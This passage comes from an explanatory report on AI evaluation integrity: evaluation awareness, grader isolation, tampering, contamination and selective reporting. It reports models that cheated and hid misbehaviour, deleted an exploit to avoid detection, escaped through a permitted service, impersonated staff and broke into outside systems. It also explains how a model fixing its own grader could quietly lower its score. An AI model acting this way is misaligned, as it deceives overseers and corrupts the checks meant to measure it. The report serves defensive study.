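Anthropic found similar evidence when it examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how behaviour changed. Without knowing the direction and size of the change, readers can't correct the results for it.

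Evaluators have sometimes declined to draw conclusions. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs expressed so much suspicion of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. AISI did report that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that awareness of the evaluation had changed the models' behavior.

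Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because a model may recognise a test without stating this in its output. With this access, evaluators can also alter the model's internal activity while it runs (called steering) and see whether its behaviour changes.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught it and told METR. METR found this reassuring, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. METR says a traditional test before release cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better. There are already signs of concealment. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview once deleted its exploit after running it, to avoid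 detection. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Models that debug their own tests

Staff may give a model the chance to corrupt its own result by asking it to edit the evaluation code. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model, through its programming tool Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model in this position could influence the systems meant to measure it.

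If staff ask a model to work on the code used to evaluate it, the model can corrupt its own result in ways that are harder to detect than an attack by an agent under test. Staff requested the code changes, so these set off no security alert, and even a small change can decide the outcome. A model could shorten a time limit while fixing a real fault, and in the invented example, cutting off one success in ten was enough to bring the expected score below the threshold. The model could also corrupt the result unintentionally. If it misunderstands how a grader should treat an unusual answer, it may make the same mistake when it repairs the grader and when it takes the test, so the grader would mark its wrong answer as correct.

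Using a different model for the repairs would remove the direct conflict of interest, though models from one developer may share the same blind spots. A person can also review each change and rerun the known-answer tests afterwards. Both steps take time, and Anthropic had used the model when time was short.

### Separating the agent from the grader

One response to cheating is to patch the flaws that allow it. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to attack benchmarks while a second agent repaired them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero within three rounds. Patching works less well when the agent and the grader share an environment by design. Moving the grader to a separate container (an isolated software environment) isn't enough if the agent's code then runs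 in that container. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which the strongest attacker still succeeded in 63% of attempts against such a grader after its makers had repeatedly hardened it.

The SplitBench framework applies an old computer security principle called privilege separation, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs. The agent works in one environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment and runs the agent's code there. A third component, the Oracle, holds the expected answers outside both environments. It sends in the test inputs, receives the outputs and decides the score.

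Suppose the agent has to write a function that returns every other letter of a word. The Oracle sends "abcdef" to the second environment and compares the output with "ace". Code that has taken over that environment can return any string, but it can't copy the expected answer because the environment never contains it. If the code returns a message saying that all tests passed, the Oracle marks it wrong. Each test or group of tests also gets a new environment, so nothing left over from one can affect the next. The grading code can be public, because only the hidden answers and a random number for each run have to stay secret.

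Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in two programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, to SplitBench at a median cost of about $10 per task. The conversion barely changed the scoring, as SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. Of 429 prepared attacks, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none, but the team had built the converted tasks to reject those attacks. In a harder trial, hostile agents could read all the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts, and none of the rest succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. Most exploited weak tests in the original tasks, which a program could pass without doing the whole job.

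Privilege separation therefore protects the verdict from forgery, but how much a pass shows still depends on the quality of the tests. It does not fully prevent misuse of the network either. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a service they were allowed to use, so a list of permitted destinations would not have stopped them. The isolation has to hold, and a model being tested for hacking ability may be good at breaking it. The system also does not stop sandbagging, since the Oracle will correctly give a zero to a model that chooses to answer wrongly.

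## How can people tamper with the evaluation code or the test data?

Anyone with access to an evaluation's expected answers, harness or stored results can change them. Separating the agent from the grader, as SplitBench does, keeps the tested model away from the expected answers but does not stop people from editing them. People can also spoil a test without editing its files, by letting its tasks into a model's training data. Such leaks are well documented, and many are accidental. Deliberate changes to a safety evaluation are so far mostly hypothetical.

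### Who could change what

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) present a threat model for tests that outside evaluators run remotely. They rate each threat by the resources it takes and by how far it depends on bad intent. An access key posted publicly by mistake ranks lowest on both scales, and a state-sponsored intrusion to steal a model or manipulate its evaluation ranks highest. An attack by a contractor with a grudge involves strong intent but takes few resources.

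Sorting the threats by access shows what each group could change and where a reviewer might find traces:

| Who | What they could change | Likely trace | Public record, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | The snapshot they give testers, the harness, training data, stored logs | Version history, or a score that a rerun does not reproduce | Training on test tasks, but no confirmed tampering with a safety evaluation |
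| Evaluator staff | Task files, answer keys, the grader, the reported score | Transcripts that disagree with the scores | No confirmed case |
| Suppliers of open-source components | Any package the harness loads | A package that does not match the project's published code | Malicious packages, with no known effect on a score |
| Outside intruders | Whatever a stolen login opens | Access logs, unless the intruder edits them too | Break-ins and attempts, with no known effect on a score |

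A small change to an answer key could be enough to bring a model's score below a safety threshold. In the invented 200-task test, the model solves 44 tasks on average, and the developer must add safeguards if it solves 40 or more. If someone corrupts the stored answers to five tasks that the model always solves, the expected score falls to 39. A known-answer test may not reveal this, because a program that submits the stored answers will still score 100% against the corrupted file. To detect the change, someone would have to compare the file with an earlier copy or find a transcript in which the grader rejected a correct answer.

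### What is documented

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of a person altering the tasks, answers, code or logs of a safety evaluation to change its result. The clearest case of changed settings was at OpenAI in July 2026, and AI agents made those changes. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that people don't tamper, because a deliberate change can look like a bug when there are no good records.

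Epoch AI, a research institute that builds and runs benchmarks, has some better evidence against widespread falsification. It compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a public test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs on models from 2023 to 2025, and most were close. But developers have different reasons to misreport results on a test that could delay a release.

The closest known case of compromised evaluation software involves LiteLLM, an open-source package for sending requests to many different AI models. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that attackers known as TeamPCP first compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. This gave them a maintainer's login, and on March 24, 2026, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for about three hours. People normally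 download the package about 3.4 million times a day, or about 425,000 times every three hours, though not all of the downloads in that period would have been the malicious versions. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes advice that anyone who had installed them should replace their access keys and, in many cases, rebuild their systems.

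Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the attack reached Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that Mercor confirmed a breach. Mercor's contractors also work on model evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). In June, Mercor told its experts that the incident had affected their personal information (*Notice of Data Breach*, 2026). There is no public sign that the attackers touched an evaluation, but they could have, since a harness that uses such a package may pass every prompt and answer through it.

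Outside intruders can be AI agents as well as people. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff during an alignment evaluation by a third party. The agents did not get any private data.

### How leaked tasks inflate a capability score

Suppose a share c of the tasks has leaked into the training data, and the model solves leaked tasks at a rate q and the others at its true rate p. Its expected score is then

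(1 − c)p + cq

If the hypothetical developer's weaker model, which has a true success rate of 17%, was trained on 20 of the 200 tasks and solves 90% of those, its expected score is 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 90% = 24.3%. The leak moves the model from below the 20% threshold to above it, which is less dangerous than an error in the other direction.

Public test problems easily leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and the fixes for these problems are public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about what they remembered of each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its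 ID.

OpenAI had first seen signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these problems required a parameter that the problem statement did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. Faulty tasks can help testers find contamination, because a model may pass them only if it has seen the answer.

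Hacking tests can have the same weakness. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) examined EVMbench, which tests whether models can find flaws in blockchain programs. EVMbench takes its 120 flaws from 40 audits, mostly public contests from 2024 and 2025. A model trained on an audit report may recognise the flaw, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model could find a new one.

How much contamination raises a score depends on how often the model saw the test tasks and on the rest of its training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of a small model on six benchmarks. The version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%, while the version trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3%. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), even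 a single copy of a maths test in the training data let models beat the score that a fitted trend predicted for models trained on clean data with unlimited computing power. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect. These models had at most 344 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

Developers often search their training data for text that matches a test, but this misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as test tasks. They found equivalents for 76% of the CodeForces test set and all of MBPP, both programming benchmarks. When they trained models on such equivalents, scores on other tasks from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 points, and by 10 to 11 points at realistic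 contamination rates. Most of the gains did not transfer to similar benchmarks.

The team behind Soofi S, a German and English language model, accidentally put paraphrased questions from the GPQA test into the model's training data. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the team's software selected data by label, and GPQA's only set of questions carries the hosting platform's default label, "train". The same mistake added questions from three other tests, including TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods.

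The model's score on the hardest GPQA questions rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the last part of training. The team noticed nothing unusual because the rise was gradual and scores on other benchmarks improved by similar amounts. Outsiders found the questions by reading the published dataset. Rerunning the test would not have revealed the problem, because a contaminated model scores just as well no matter who tests it.

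The team withdrew its GPQA scores. To address the cause, it now checks every dataset against a list based on the original publications. It also screens its training data for word sequences that overlap with its tests, but paraphrased questions could get past this screening.

### METR's public and private tasks

If models benefit from leaks, they should do better on public tasks than on comparable private ones. METR checked its time horizons for this difference. It has published the prompts and solutions of 34 of its 228 tasks (about 15%), with a request not to train on them. Leaving these tasks out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, raising some and lowering others. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

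When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for most of the drop. Those tasks come from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, five of which are in METR's suite. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. RE-Bench rewards optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at outside RE-Bench. METR therefore suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

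METR's explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. All five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public, so excluding public tasks removes a type of work the model is especially good at, and its horizon would fall even without a leak. METR would need private tasks of the same kind to separate the two explanations. Using the lower figure as a precaution could be a mistake, because if the model's RE-Bench results are genuine, 7 hours understates what it can do.

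### Training on a safety test

In a test of a model's behaviour, contamination makes the model look safer than it is. One of Anthropic's tests puts models in fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented scenarios that resembled this test. Training on examples of good behaviour alone reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 22% to 15%. When the model in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples.

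However, this training did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. It had mostly fixed the symptom that the test measured and made the wider problem harder to detect. Anthropic saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on those scenarios.

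Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations that didn't resemble the test, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better in an automated audit. A low misalignment rate is stronger evidence for this model because it wasn't trained on anything like the test. Readers can judge this only if the developer reports what the model was trained on.

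### The FrontierMath dispute

A developer's access to a test can cast doubt on its model's score even if nobody shows that the model was trained on the tasks. In late 2024, OpenAI reported a record score for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems that Epoch AI had announced in November. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set.

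Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) covered the reaction. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. It also said, in a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

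Outsiders could not check a verbal agreement, and Epoch was still finalising the holdout set, 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Even without training on a test, a developer with access to it can use it to choose between versions of a model, which also inflates the final score.

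### Protecting the tasks

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, publishes its practices for protecting its evaluations and its rules on independence from developers. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly compares models' performance on this set with their performance on its other tasks. A large gap suggests that the other tasks have leaked.

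Small leaks are harder to detect this way. Suppose the invented test had 150 shared tasks and 50 private ones. With a true rate of 22% on both, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.1716/150 + 0.1716/50) ≈ 0.068, or nearly 7 points, so testers could easily mistake a 10-point gain from a leak for chance. The gains that Spiesberger and colleagues found on unseen tasks suggest that reworded copies can also raise the holdout score, in which case there may be no gap.

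A holdout set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same holdout among the ways that test information can reach a model, because the developer learns a little from each score about which changes help. Testing a model on the developer's own servers also exposes the tasks to the developer, so an evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep or use them.

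SecureBio puts canary strings in its evaluations and looks for tasks that have leaked to the public. A canary string is unique text that developers can search for when they filter training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on a file that contained it. The string keeps a task out of training data only if developers filter strictly, as OpenAI recommends, and the string stays with the task. People can copy or paraphrase a question without the string, so a model that can't reproduce the string may still have been trained on the question.

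When SecureBio runs private evaluations for a developer, it withholds the solutions and scoring information even for tasks outside the holdout set, though a developer could still work out some answers. SecureBio also reports only summary statistics, so developers cannot identify particular tasks and optimise for them. It forbids developers to train on any part of its evaluations. This ban is hard to enforce from outside, but SecureBio says its procedures are robust to harmful misuse even if a developer breaks the contract.

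Keeping a test private makes it harder for others to find mistakes in it. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Outsiders could not audit a private test this way, or check scores on it from summary statistics. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety scores for many models, keeps its test items private for the same reason as SecureBio. SecureBio partly makes up for the lost scrutiny by publishing corrections, and it plans to state which of its evaluations are private, shared or public.

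### Protecting the files

SecureBio's published practices deal mainly with leaks. Detecting altered files takes other measures, such as hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes completely if someone changes a single character of an answer key. Testers can publish the hashes before a test without revealing the tasks, and an auditor with access to the files can later confirm that they haven't changed. Tlaie and Farrell also recommend hashing the model, so that nobody can swap in a less dangerous one unnoticed, and keeping tamper-evident logs of the whole evaluation.

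A hash can't show that the answers were correct when it was made, or that the harness used the hashed files. Hardware-backed proof can help show which files the harness used. The hash also has to be stored where anyone who can edit the files can't change it, or they could replace both.

Pinning dependencies means fixing the exact version of every package that the harness loads, including packages that other packages bring in. A harness pinned to LiteLLM 1.82.6, the last safe version before the attack, would not have installed the malicious versions, but a harness that always fetched the newest version might have. Pinning also delays security fixes and gives no protection if the chosen version was already malicious.

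With two-person review, a second person has to approve every change to the tasks, answer keys or code. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a change that looks harmless, such as a slightly shorter time limit. Review also depends on people following the procedure. An intruder can bypass it by editing the stored answers directly, but a hash published beforehand would still expose the change.

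## How does selective reporting make a true score misleading?

Even if nobody alters a file, a developer can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish and how to describe them. Every number in its report may be correct. The result still lacks integrity, because the developer has left out something that would change a reader's conclusion. Selective reporting takes several forms:

| Form | In the invented test |
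|---|---|
| Reporting the best of several runs or variants | The developer runs the test ten times and publishes the lowest score |
| Testing one version and releasing another | It tests an early snapshot and releases a later, stronger one |
| Leaving out unfavourable tests | It drops a second set of hacking tasks, on which the model scored 30% |
| Choosing the threshold after seeing the result | It sees a score of 22% and then sets the limit at 25% |
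| Omitting the elicitation effort | It reports 14% without mentioning that the model had a small token budget |
| Publishing after the decision | It releases the model in March and the report in June, when criticism can no longer affect the release |

A developer can do most of these things without meaning to deceive. A team that reruns a test whenever the score looks wrong and stops when it looks right has selected a result, even if the team had a sensible reason for each rerun.

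### The lowest of ten runs

Suppose the hypothetical developer runs its test ten times, each time with 200 fresh tasks of the same kind, and publishes only the lowest score. The model's true success rate is 22%, and a single run typically misses it by about 2.9 percentage points. Some runs will score above the true rate by chance and others below it. The lowest score is therefore likely to be below the true rate, and the more runs the developer has to choose from, the further below it is likely to be.

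The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve (the first order statistic) lies on average about 1.54 standard errors below the mean. The published score therefore averages 22 − 1.54 × 2.9 ≈ 17.5%, or 35 tasks, five below the threshold of 40.

| Runs | Average of the lowest score | Chance that at least one run is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0% | 22% |
| 2 | 20.3% | 40% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 53% |
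| 5 | 18.6% | 72% |
| 10 | 17.5% | 92% |

The first few extra runs add the most to the developer's chance of getting a score that allows release without safeguards. With only three extra runs, that chance is above 50%.

If the developer uses the same 200 tasks in every run, the scores vary less than they would with fresh tasks. Suppose the model always solves 24 tasks, always fails 136 and has an even chance on each of the other 40. It still solves 44 on average, but the lowest of ten runs averages about 39. The chance that at least one run falls below the threshold is about 55%, compared with 92% for fresh tasks.

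Publishing all ten runs would give readers a reliable estimate instead of a misleading one. With fresh tasks in each run, they contain 2,000 attempts, and their average has a standard error of 0.9 points. The chance of that average falling below 20% is less than 2%.

### The Leaderboard Illusion and Llama 4

The best-documented case of picking from several results comes from Chatbot Arena, which is a popularity ranking, not a safety test. Users of the public website enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns these votes into a score for each AI model. A high score brings publicity, so developers want the highest result.

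*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. The researchers identified anonymous models in contests from January to March 2025 and traced 27 private variants to Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Meta had 43 if a separate leaderboard for image tasks is included. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

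To measure how much a developer can gain by testing several variants and reporting only the best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to a leaderboard without telling its operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The researchers also simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. On the leaderboard's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

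LMArena, the operator, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error. It also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants.

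The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about ±20 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That is closer to LMArena's estimate than to the 100 points in the paper's summary, but it could still move a model several places where scores are close together.

LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in, and a variant that is truly better deserves its higher score. This defence is reasonable as long as the developer releases the variant it picked.

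The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released was different from the one ranked on LMArena. The ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", reached second place in early April 2025, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, and users were confused because they didn't find Maverick that good. LMArena explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the released version to the site. The votes for the experimental version were real, but people could learn little from them about the model they could download.

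The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the April 30, 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Arena marks scores from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it.

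Arena did not adopt the main recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Developers can still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. Arena also requires only 1,000 votes for a rating, a third of the number in LMArena's estimate. Because chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, the 11 points in that estimate would become about 19. Arena warns readers about this by labeling the rating preliminary, but they still can't see how many variants the developer tried.

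### Scores without a stated threshold

Safety reports can also mislead by leaving out how the developer got from its scores to its conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was safe.

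If a developer doesn't report a threshold for a test, readers can't tell whether it chose one after seeing the score. For example, OpenAI concluded that its o3 model had not reached the company's high-risk threshold for biology, though it was "on the cusp". The model had matched or clearly beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and OpenAI didn't state what score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which of them the decision depended on.

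Stein-Perlman also criticised weak elicitation. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72.

The number of attempts matters so much because chances add up quickly. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

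1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. OpenAI reported 12 attempts for hacking tasks and Anthropic reported 30, according to a July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Counting a task as solved after one success in 30 attempts is a sound way to test what a persistent attacker could do, but only if the report includes the number of attempts. The table lists no number of attempts for Google DeepMind or Meta, and no tests for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

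A developer can also leave out a limitation it has already acknowledged. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test could no longer rule out danger because models had become too good at it. Its report on the Claude 4 models listed their scores on the same test as below the threshold but didn't repeat the warning.

Stein-Perlman called his elicitation examples cherry-picked, because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis. His criticism shows that readers couldn't check the companies' conclusions, most of which may still have been correct. However, Meta's claim to have ruled out dangerous hacking abilities clearly lacked support.

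Some 2026 reports give more context for their scores. Anthropic's August Risk Report describes CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic estimates that a model able to fully replace its research staff would score 85%, and its strongest internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. Readers can compare the two numbers, but both depend on the choice of tasks, and Anthropic had removed those that an earlier model solved reliably. Anthropic also gives wide error bars for Model 2's score on a general capability index.

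A developer and an outside reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a stated threshold. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic concluded that its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. No simple score measures the pace of research, so both conclusions involve judgement.

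Anthropic had also changed the wording of two thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold.

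There may be good reasons for the new wording, and Anthropic disclosed it. But the change helps the developer in the same way as raising the 20% limit to 25% after a score of 22%. Mowshowitz accepts that developers sometimes need to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to make strict ones. He argues that they should need much stronger reasons when a decision is pending, and should sometimes honour a threshold even if they now think it is mistaken. Reporting the result under both wordings would show readers how much difference the change makes.

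### Anthropic's revised risk rating

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low". In August the company retrospectively changed that rating to "low" because it had discovered a gap in its safeguards.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious conversations. Many of the vendors that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even less sophisticated attackers.

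Anthropic used a language model to search the old conversations, and the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a random sample of 30 from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it hasn't found.

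The omission in February was apparently honest, since Anthropic didn't know about the gap, which had existed for about nine months by then. Even a perfectly accurate test of the classifiers would not have revealed it, because such a test measures how well they work when they are running. The rating also depended on where they were deployed, and the February report had not considered the contractor platforms at all.

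The correction is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to disclose a mistake, but it also shows that the company's original review missed a route to the models. A developer that never looks for such gaps will have no corrections to publish, so a lack of corrections doesn't show that a developer has better safeguards.

The lack of apparent misuse suggests that the earlier decision to keep the models available did little harm, but it doesn't show that the evidence behind the decision was adequate. Anthropic would need to ask whether it would have made the same decision at a rating of "low" and with the contractor platforms open. Outsiders can't tell how far the estimate moved, because "very low" and "low" have no published probabilities.

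The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Axios and most other outlets led with this change. Anthropic made it for different reasons, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and greater uncertainty, although it thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The retrospective change to the weapons rating was easier to miss in a 186-page document. A short, dated list of changes attached to the original report would be more useful to people who had relied on it. Anthropic did this with its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, it clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system.

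Another part of the February report had problems that an outside reviewer could find from the evidence itself. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the rating, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests. Its review came out in May, too late to change the release decision.

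Anthropic tried to catch omissions in the August report before publication. It gave a Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft left out or misrepresented anything. The model found the section largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The reviewer was one of the models under assessment, so its approval carries little weight. Its objections are more useful, because they identify particular omissions that a human reviewer with the same access could check. (Anthropic also had the right to redact the separate review of this section by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, but did not use it.)

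### Preregistration and complete registers

Preregistration means committing to a plan before seeing the results. For a safety evaluation, the plan would name the snapshot, tasks, harness, budget, number of runs, analysis method and threshold, as well as the decision that should follow each outcome. The developer can deposit the plan with an outside body, or publish a hash of it if the details are sensitive. In the invented example, the developer would commit to one run of 200 tasks and to adding safeguards if the model solves at least 40 (20%). It could not then raise the threshold to 25% or secretly run the test nine more times.

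A complete register lists every run that anyone started, including those that crashed or that the team abandoned. A plan can't foresee every fault, and a developer may have a good reason to repeat a test, such as a server failure partway through. With a register, readers can see each discarded run and the reason for discarding it. They can also see whether the team found faults only in runs with inconvenient scores. Developers can state the number of runs in a reporting checklist, but readers need the register to confirm it.

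A register's scope also has to be clear. After Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs. US Representative Greg Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation these runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents. The number of runs alone doesn't show whether the three incidents are a complete count or only the ones found so far.

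If only preregistered results counted, however, testers would miss real dangers. An unplanned review uncovered those three break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began searching its old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Testers often discover hazards by following up a strange transcript or trying an unplanned attack, which a fixed plan could discourage.

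Exploratory findings are stronger evidence of danger than of safety. If a tester finds one working jailbreak after a thousand failed attempts, the jailbreak is real, and the failures only show that it was hard to find. But if a developer tries ten versions of a test and one gives a reassuring score, readers need the other nine results to interpret it. A sensible rule would therefore count any confirmed hazard against release, whether or not the test that found it was planned, but require a preregistered test to support a claim that a model is below a threshold.

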